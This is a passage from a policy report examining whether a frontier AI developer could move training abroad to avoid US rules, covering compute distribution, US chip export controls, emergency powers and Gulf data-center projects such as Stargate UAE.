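This result depends mostly on the condition that training happens at a single site. China's two million H100e at the end of 2025 could have completed 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks if they had all been in one cluster, and the 3.6 million in other countries could have done it in about eight days. The shortage abroad is therefore more of very large sites than of chips. If developers learn to train well across many sites, more countries could host training runs of this size.

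The answer also depends on which training run the law covers. Larch's imagined license starts at 10^26 FLOP, and 29,000 H100e, less than 0.1% of the world's stock, could complete a run of that size in 100 days. Even Horinger, which an American company could hardly use, would need only five weeks. Many countries probably have at least 29,000 H100e, and the number of such countries grows every year while the threshold stays the same. But by late 2026 a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is well behind the frontier in compute, so Larch could avoid the license much more easily by training a weaker model abroad than by training its best one there.

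Moving the research as well would be harder. The half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and development, about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, equaled nearly a quarter of all the AI chips outside the United States and China. A company of OpenAI's size could perhaps have found room abroad for a final training run, but moving the experiments behind that run would have required taking over a large share of other countries' chips.

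Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford surveyed where the largest cloud companies rent out AI chips and what kind customers could get in each place, then sorted countries into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" host chips advanced enough to be useful for developing models. Those in the "Compute South" host chips better suited to running finished models. The "Compute Desert", which includes most of the world's countries, has no AI chips in the public cloud.

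The division is meant as a guide to regulatory power. A state in the Compute North can set conditions for training because developers train on its territory. A state in the Compute South can do the same for deployment, while a Desert country depends on chips under other governments' laws. Under this division, Larch could rent chips for training in the North and serve customers from the South, but it could do neither in the Desert unless somebody first built a data center there.

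The Compute North is too broad a category for frontier training, though. A country belongs to it if a cloud company offers the right type of chip there, whether the site has two thousand or two hundred thousand. The census also leaves out private clusters, which companies build for their own use, and it only covers the situation in early 2024. Since then, the requirements of a frontier run have risen so much that most of the Compute North would now be little better able to host one than the South.

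### Location, ownership and use

A chip's location, its owner and its user can each give a government authority over it, and the three often point to different countries.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. The estimate combines company disclosures with the work of outside analysts and covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

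The 71 percent that these five companies own and the 72 percent located in the United States overlap heavily, but each figure includes chips that the other leaves out. Colossus 2 counts only toward the 72 percent, because it is in Tennessee but does not belong to any of the five. A Microsoft data center in Europe or Asia counts only toward the 71 percent. The share of the world's compute that US law can reach, through either the owner or the location, is therefore larger than either figure. It is unclear how much larger, because Epoch AI's ownership data do not break the chips down by country.

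Users are a third group, and Epoch AI stresses that the ownership figures do not track them. Anthropic is the main user of New Carlisle, which Amazon owns, and OpenAI uses Oracle's chips in Abilene. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay a competitor up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2.

A site can involve more than one landlord and one tenant. Under an early plan for Abilene, recorded in the Epoch AI cluster database, Oracle would lease the site, Microsoft would lease it from Oracle, and OpenAI would rent it from Microsoft. If a rule applied to "the operator", each of the three companies might argue that the term meant one of the others.

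Many developers rent chips, so the chips in one country may be used by developers in another. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* makes this point about cloud services. For example, a company in Beijing may train a model in Malaysia, and a company in Paris may train one in Texas.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, openly published models and much else. Little of this capacity is idle. Hourly GPU prices rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that wanted to rent 290,000 H100e abroad for 100 days would have to outbid the current users, and it would need the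 chips in one cluster.

Who owns the chips matters as much to the argument about flight as where they are. If Larch rents chips in Country B from Oracle, the US government can still give orders to both companies. If Larch rents from a local company, the US government can give orders only to Larch. If a local developer takes Larch's place, neither the company renting the chips nor the one that owns them is American.

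Ownership and location also differ elsewhere in the AI supply chain. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare the positions countries hold through their companies with those they hold through their territory. Switzerland holds nine positions through its companies and one through its territory, while Vietnam holds one through its companies and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov write that neither companies nor territory alone is enough to give a government control.

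The United States is unusual in that most of the world's AI compute is both located on its territory and owned by its companies. When a foreign company owns chips and runs them abroad, US influence over them rests largely on the conditions the government set before the chips were shipped.

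## Can the United States stop chips, or a whole company, from leaving?

The US government has the legal power to stop an American developer from taking advanced chips abroad, but as of the end of 2026 it rarely uses that power against American companies. They need no license to send such chips to Canada, Britain, Norway, Japan or the European Union. The government requires licenses mainly for exports to China, to most buyers in the Gulf, and to foreign companies in parts of Southeast Asia, but it could extend the requirement to other countries within days. It also has emergency powers that could probably keep a whole company from moving abroad, though courts have limited those powers.

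### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a chip can reach Norway without entering the United States. US export law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule. This rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

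An advanced chip made abroad comes under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the direct product of certain US software or technology, or if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is itself a product of US technology. Nearly every advanced AI chip meets one of these tests, because chip designers use American design software and factories such as TSMC's use American machines. A developer that designed its own chip in Europe would still have to follow US law when TSMC shipped it.

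Chips remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) after the first sale. The regulations cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A Norwegian data center that wants to sell used chips to a company in Dubai therefore has to check US law first. In 2020 the US government applied a version of these rules to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, which had been one of its largest customers.

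Whether a shipment under the EAR needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations a second on them.

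The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destination countries into overlapping groups. Its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* divides Group D into five parts: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear technology, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The current chip controls began on October 7, 2022, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They targeted China, and a year later BIS extended them to most countries in D:1 and D:4.

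### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

A week before it left office, the Biden administration announced a much wider system, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the framework introduced a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

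Exceptions then divided the world into three tiers, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Eighteen close partners kept unrestricted access to chips. China and other countries under arms embargoes faced an effective ban. Buyers in every other country could get chips, subject to various caps, if they met strict conditions.

The framework also required US hyperscalers to keep at least 50 percent of their installed compute in the United States. This is the closest any US rule has come to forbidding the relocation of AI compute. It would have applied to cloud companies, not to developers as such, but it would have left Larch with less foreign capacity to rent from them.

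The Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS enforced the worldwide chip license only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operated. The license requirement for those companies dates from 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

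### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, BIS replaced this arrangement with an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately but can be revised after a comment period. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. It keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls a major development. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule.

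The November rule restores the license requirement for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5. That requirement covers Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman because they are in D:4, the missile group. They were placed in that group long before any policy on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman. The bureau has granted some licenses for large Gulf projects.

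The United Arab Emirates has its own rule. In July 2026 BIS moved the country from D:4 to A:5, its most favored group, but kept the chip license requirement for most recipients there. The Federal Register lists the exceptions: the country's government agencies, the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI). Anthropic is not among them. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), the approvals of G42 and Core42 lapse in April 2027 unless the two companies become US companies, and the United States can revise the whole arrangement at any time. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no change to the UAE arrangement.

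The November rule also adds five countries outside these groups: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up with forbidden users. The Commerce Department can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser. In these five countries, the requirement does not cover chips going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipment.

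This exclusion gives Larch a reason to remain American. As a Californian company, it could send 30,000 chips to its own site in Malaysia without a license, but it would need one if it moved its parent company to Singapore. A Malaysian cloud company buying the chips to rent to Larch would also need a license, so the exclusion favors American-owned sites.

#### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

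For years, renting chips over a network fell outside export control. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. Several Chinese companies that could not import chips were therefore able to rent them in third countries.

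The November rule narrows this gap. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to give significant compute to a company based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule applies wherever the data center is, and it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

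"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives about 760 chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

This threshold is far below what frontier training needs. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would complete about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and would need about ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is low enough to cover any Chinese customer that could come near the frontier, and many that could not.

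BIS also tried to stop customers from dividing their work between sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the 12,000,000 figure applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads over a network as if they were one. The control also covers a later change of use. If a data center in Japan buys chips for local customers and then starts renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, the new use counts as a transfer that needs a license. Data centers that were already providing such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

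None of this limits how much foreign compute Larch can rent, since Larch is American. But the control shows how BIS could restrict renting if it wanted to keep American developers from training abroad. The control regulates the chips, over which BIS has clear authority, and makes their use depend on who the customer is. BIS's authority over the rental itself is less certain. The think tank IAPS writes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that export controls do not clearly cover compute rented through the cloud, and that the bill of that name would settle the matter. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes it as concerning remote access by foreign persons. The bill would therefore do little to stop Larch from renting abroad as an American company, though it could matter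 if Larch became a foreign one.

#### Chip factories and model weights

A developer might try to avoid the controls on Nvidia's chips by designing its own. BIS anticipated this, at least for designers in suspect countries, and wrote a rule for chip factories and packaging companies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the rule covers logic chips made with roughly the 16/14-nanometer process, which is well behind the latest, and more advanced ones. A factory must presume that such a chip is an AI chip for data centers unless the designer has approved status or other evidence shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country to which exports need a license. If Larch moved to such a country, it could have trouble getting a Taiwanese factory to supply even chips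 it designed itself.

By contrast, the rule removes a restriction on model weights by deleting ECCN 4E091, the export classification that the Diffusion Rule created for the weights of large closed models. US export law no longer has a license requirement specific to weights, although general bans on supplying sanctioned parties still apply. Larch could therefore send partly trained weights between Texas and Norway without a license.

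### Where an American developer needs no license

The November rule leaves out the destinations that matter most for a US developer. Canada, Britain, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and every European Union member state are outside Group D and are not among the five added countries. An ordinary commercial shipment of AI chips to any of them needs no license, regardless of its size. The same is true of many countries with smaller AI industries, such as Mexico, Chile and Kenya.

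| Destination | License for an American company? | License for a local company? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Britain, EU states, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India | No | No, unless the chips will give Chinese or other D:5 companies significant compute |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No, if the exporter reports the shipment | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for eight named companies and their subsidiaries | Yes, except for government agencies, G42 and Core42 |
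| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | Yes | Yes |
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes | Yes |

Larch could therefore avoid the imagined license for training runs on US soil by shipping its 30,000 chips to a site in northern Norway and training there. It would not need permission to ship the chips or to train. The second premise of the argument against flight is that new chips often need US permission to leave for another country. This is true for much of the world, but not for the countries Larch would most likely choose.

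The government could change this quickly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its controls without first giving notice or inviting comments, as its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. BIS filed the November rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. The rule for the United Arab Emirates took effect the day BIS filed it.

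Policy is also hard to predict. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China and began reviewing license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. It relaxed the rules for the Emirates in July and tightened those for Southeast Asia in November. A developer planning a large site in Norway has to assume that the rules may change before the site is finished.

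A new license requirement would be most effective at stopping chips that are still in the United States or at a factory in Taiwan. It could not bring back chips already running abroad. According to Hogan Lovells, the May 2026 guidance did not, for the time being, require data centers to stop using chips they may have received without a necessary license.

But a developer needs new chips continually. The world's AI capacity more than triples every year, so a company that could buy no more chips would lose about 70 percent of its share of that capacity in a year. It might manage one frontier run abroad before the government reacted, but would then find it much harder to keep up with its competitors.

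### The case that a whole company cannot leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the California AI safety research organization Redwood Research, considers a more drastic move, in which a company tries to escape US government leverage altogether. The company might want to do this because of restrictive regulation or because officials have used the state's power against it. It would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of American control, since renting abroad from a US cloud company would still leave the government with leverage.

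The essay argues that the president would not need Congress to stop chips or a company from leaving. Moving a company's own chips abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the government could require a license and refuse to grant it. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, a president can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Almost any company moving abroad would have to make such transactions, for example with a foreign landlord, bank or parent company. Violating export controls or IEEPA can lead to prison.

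A secret departure would be practically impossible. A frontier company would need to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers often move at a time. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Any cloud company, bank or shipping firm that helped would also risk prosecution.

The company might instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research expects that it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. It would lose most of its compute, and the US government could press chipmakers not to sell it more chips by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. It would also lose access to US investors and banks, and to any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States, so paying salaries would become difficult.

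The last part of the argument concerns political will. Redwood Research compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It expects weeks of headlines, concern that other companies would follow, and strong pressure on the president to act. The government's July 2025 AI Action Plan calls American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The government has been more lenient about chip sales abroad, but those sales profit Nvidia and other American companies, while a developer's departure would bring the country very little.

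The argument is convincing for a sudden and complete break, because the company would have to overcome all of several obstacles, while the government would need only one or two of them to work. It is less relevant to whether an American company can train abroad while remaining American, which is all Larch needs to do to avoid a license for runs on US soil. Larch can keep its bank, its investors and its Californian engineers. To stop Larch, the government would have to block an ordinary business decision that its own export rules currently permit.

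### What emergency powers cannot do

IEEPA is broad, but since 1988 it has contained an exemption, which Congress widened in 1994, that bars the president from using it to regulate the import or export of information and informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". In 2020, President Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked parts of the ban, finding that it probably went beyond the act because TikTok's users were exchanging informational materials. TikTok later faced a ban under a separate law, which Congress passed in 2024 and the Supreme Court upheld.

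Redwood Research assumes that the government could use IEEPA to block the transfer of model weights, but this power is less certain than its power to block payments. A file of weights is information in the everyday sense, and a company can send it over a network like a film or a book. The government could argue that weights are more like a machine than a publication, because people use them to perform tasks rather than read them. No court appears to have decided the question.

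The exemption would stop helping a company if BIS restored the license requirement for weights, because the exemption doesn't cover some exports that the government controls under other laws. The company could then argue that the requirement violated its freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the court left room for the government to regulate code based on what it does, and weights express ideas less plainly than source code does.

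A second limit comes from the wording of the act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorize the president's tariffs. Redwood Research considers that case significantly different because tariffs are taxes, while the measures it has in mind are outright restrictions. This is probably right, since the act explicitly mentions blocking transactions but not tariffs. Still, the justices read the act closely in a case about the president's main economic policy, and they might do so again if a president declared a foreign emergency because an American company wanted to move to Toronto. The act requires a threat whose source is at least in substantial part outside the United States, though courts have usually accepted presidents' word on that.

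A company could also claim that the government was punishing it. Redwood Research mentions that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of a dispute over how the military may use the company's models. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one under a different law. A developer that tried to leave could not count on winning, and it could spend a year or more in litigation while its assets were frozen.

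The government has much less power over people. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money, but argues that what they remember would not be enough to compete. There is a precedent for restricting where people work. Rhodium Group reports that after October 2022, BIS forced American toolmakers to remove their service engineers from advanced chip factories in China, and foreign toolmakers had to withdraw staff with US passports. Applying such a rule to engineers in Canada or France would be far more hostile, and BIS has shown no sign of planning to do so.

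### Slow moves and friendly countries

A company could leave gradually, for example by putting its next data center in Norway, hiring more researchers in London, and letting its American sites age. Each step would look like normal expansion, and none would cause the shock that much of the argument about political will in Redwood Research's essay depends on. The essay still predicts a substantial backlash. As evidence that the government would resist, it cites the Diffusion Rule, which required hyperscalers to keep half their compute in the United States, but notes that the rule is no longer in place.

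That evidence now points the other way. The government never enforced the demand and repealed it in November 2026 without setting another quota. It exempted American companies from the new license requirement in five countries and named eight American companies that may freely take chips to the Emirates. These are the policies of a government that wants American companies to build abroad. The government might change them if a developer openly said it was building abroad to escape US law, but a careful developer would not say so.

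Gradual relocation has its own weakness. Redwood Research points out that the company would remain tied to American banks, cloud providers and investors for most of the process. It could move its training beyond the reach of a territorial rule quite early, but escaping US law itself would take much longer, and the government could stop the relocation at any point.

Allied countries are the obvious hosts because they need no license, but they are also exposed to American pressure. Redwood Research lists three cases in which the United States successfully used such pressure: it pressed international banks to disclose Americans' holdings, threatened allies to make them enforce chip restrictions against China, and used secondary sanctions to make European companies comply with its measures against Iran. Redwood also suggests that sanctions on a departing developer could target only the company's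 leaders and its access to particular American services, which would do less damage to relations with the host.

Allies do not always give in to American pressure. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands had updated their export controls on chipmaking equipment but, despite a long American campaign, refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already installed in China. Both governments were protecting their own industries. A country that had just attracted a frontier AI developer would have at least as much to protect, and it would gain nothing from blocking an American company's move there, unlike with an arms embargo or a sanctions program.

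Everything so far assumes that the federal government wants to stop the move. It probably would if it had written the strict rule itself, since letting Larch train in Norway would defeat the rule's purpose. But the strict rule might come from a state. If California, which has no power over exports, capped training compute and Larch responded by building in Norway, the state would need the federal government to hold back the chips. Federal officials might prefer that Larch move to Texas, but they would have little reason to protect California's cap, and the Justice Department has already gone to court against one state's AI law.

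### Developers' threats to leave

Redwood Research concludes that AI companies will be unable to fight regulation by threatening to relocate, which it says they have tried before. But US export law could not have stopped the moves involved in the best-known examples.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. Altman had been threatening to withdraw a product from a market. OpenAI had no need to move its training, which was already in the United States.

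Other threats concerned California. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed a state AI safety bill, SB 1047, in a letter warning that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, though OpenAI was only one of many opponents. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of resistance to the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave.

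Elon Musk did carry out such a threat. In July 2024 he announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, citing a California law on schools and gender identity as the final reason. SpaceX kept its large factory near Los Angeles. Moving the headquarters on paper was easier than moving the factory would have been, and neither would have required a license.

A developer that wanted to pressure Washington today could threaten to build its next large data center in Canada or Norway instead of Texas, taking the construction jobs and tax revenue with it. This would be more believable than a threat to emigrate, because the company would stay American and keep its existing sites, and the export rules of December 2026 would allow it to build there.

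## Could the Gulf states host frontier training under looser rules?

A new site in Abu Dhabi could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months once its first two buildings are full of chips. Saudi Arabia plans sites of similar size. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has much binding law on AI training, so the Gulf looks like the best place outside the United States for a developer that wants a large site and light rules. But American companies supply the chips and will run the Abu Dhabi site, and the US government has several ways to cut it off. A developer could use the Gulf to avoid a rule that covers only US soil, but probably not if the US government objected.

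### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati agreement centers on a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts (GW) of data-center capacity, about four times the power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 will build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The two governments reserved its compute for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and promised to improve checks on customers' identities.

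G42 is very close to the state. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

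According to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, the agreement lets the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with deliveries timed to match Emirati investments in American technology. Washington was therefore seeking investment as well as security.

During the same visit, Saudi Arabia announced a target of 6.6 GW of data-center capacity within a decade, according to Alexander (2026) in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute. At the end of 2024, the six Gulf monarchies together had only about 1 GW installed or under construction, most of it for ordinary cloud computing.

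### Who controls Stargate UAE

The first large project on the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster. G42 pays for the buildings, and its subsidiary Khazna constructs them. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reported at the launch that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center. Nvidia supplies GB300 systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

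At Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, the owner and the user of the chips are both American. In Abu Dhabi, the likely owner is G42, which answers to the ruling family. If the US and UAE governments fell out, G42 would have the chips and buildings, while OpenAI would have the model and most of the knowledge needed to train it.

The US government released the chips slowly. It issued the first licenses under the agreement in the autumn of 2025, after months of talks about the promised Emirati investments. These licenses covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. That November the government allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said officials would keep monitoring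 compliance.

One GB300 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, so 35,000 of them equal roughly 88,000 H100e, about a third of what Epoch AI expects in the first two buildings. To fill the rest, G42 would have needed further approvals or chips licensed to an American partner.

Washington then loosened its controls in July 2026 with license exemptions that cover G42, OpenAI and Oracle. The Commerce Department justified the exemptions by citing the UAE's help during the war with Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return, in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

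The department also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the Abu Dhabi government. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on the commerce secretary to testify about the risks to national security. The episode is a reason to doubt that officials will use their power over Gulf chips only for the purposes written into the rules.

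### The first 200 megawatts

On December 8, 2026, G42 announced that Khazna had finished the two buildings that will house the first 200 megawatts (MW) of Stargate UAE. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular use, and Khazna is preparing for the next phase. The site is therefore probably not yet running any customer's work. The buildings were finished a few months later than the date Kamel (2025) had reported a year earlier in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*.

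Epoch AI expects the two buildings to hold about 253,000 H100e. It projects about 2 million H100e and 1,000 MW of IT power for the whole cluster in early 2028. At the 40 percent utilization assumed for the American and Chinese sites, a developer with exclusive use of the chips would need the following times:

| Stage of Stargate UAE | Capacity (H100e) | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
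|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chips approved for G42 in November 2025 | 88,000 | 33 days | 11 months |
| First 200 MW, fully equipped | 253,000 | 11 days | 114 days |
| Full 1,000 MW, as projected | 2,021,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days |

The full cluster would thus finish a training run in two weeks that would take Colossus 2 about 20 days. Even the first two buildings would have twice the capacity of Bayin Ulanqab, the larger of the two Chinese campuses in Inner Mongolia, and could train a model that would count as frontier-sized in late 2026.

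By 2028, however, the largest training runs will probably be much bigger. If they keep growing four- or fivefold a year, they will reach between 1.6 × 10^28 and 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP by early that year. The full Stargate UAE could complete about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, between a quarter and a little under half of that. A developer could still train a very capable model there, but matching the largest American runs would take longer or require more sites.

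The date also looks early. Epoch AI updated its page in November 2026, but its latest satellite image is a year older and shows no clear sign of work on a third building. The first two took about 18 months from land clearing to completion. If Khazna started the other eight together in January 2027 and built them at the same pace, it would finish in mid-2028. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported in October that G42 expected the full gigawatt to take three years, which points to late 2028.

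Chip supply could also hold the project back. Epoch AI infers from reports of the export agreements that G42 or Oracle can acquire about 100,000 top chips a year. That would fill the first two buildings but fall far short for the other eight, unless each new chip matched more than 15 H100s. The projection therefore assumes deliveries above that estimate, which the July exemption made legally possible.

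### Humain and its American partners

Saudi Arabia started later and has spread its plans over more partners. It launched Humain in May 2025 as a subsidiary of its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, to lead its AI work. Alexander lists partnerships with Amazon ($5 billion) and the data-center company AirTrunk ($3 billion), a plan with Cisco and the chipmaker AMD for 1 GW by 2030, and 500 MW with Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. In January 2026 a state infrastructure fund provided $1.2 billion toward Humain's first 250 MW.

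The xAI project matters most for frontier training because xAI is a frontier developer that already trains on very large clusters. If the 500 MW project used chips as efficient as those planned for the first buildings in Abu Dhabi, it would have about 630,000 H100e and could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 46 days. The 35,000 GB300s that Humain received permission to buy would take 11 months to do the same.

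By September 2026, Humain had not secured all its funding and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The company said its plan for more than 6 GW was on schedule despite the war.

Saudi Arabia did not get exemptions like the UAE's, so the US government can review each shipment to the Saudi projects and has less need for emergency powers or new rules to stop a project.

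### Training or inference?

Public statements about Stargate UAE suggest that it is meant mainly for inference. In their joint announcement, in DC Post MEA's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, the companies promise "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers for nearby users. The U.S. Department of Commerce likewise described a regional platform for the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometers. Training doesn't benefit from being close to users because none are waiting for a reply.

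The partners also talk mostly about customers. OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE and to support its use in government, health care and education. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. In October 2026, G42's chief executive described AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

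None of this rules out training. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also describes Stargate as a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world". The GB300 can train models as well as run them, and the first two buildings will put enough of these chips in one place for a large training run. The Commerce Department's published statement on the November licenses mentions no ban on training. G42 and Humain have both worked on their own language models, though none has been at the frontier.

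The most likely use is therefore inference, with some training of regional models and perhaps some research. OpenAI could change that mix without building anything, if its contracts and any unpublished license conditions allowed it. It would have to take capacity away from paying customers for weeks or months, which would be expensive but hard to detect in satellite images.

### Iranian attacks and the revised campus

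The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The attacks caused structural damage and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video in which they named Stargate UAE as a possible target and claimed to show its location. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

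Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was quietly revising the whole 5 GW project. Four of its sources expected a network of data centers across the country instead of one large campus. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, but that the project's details were under continuous review.

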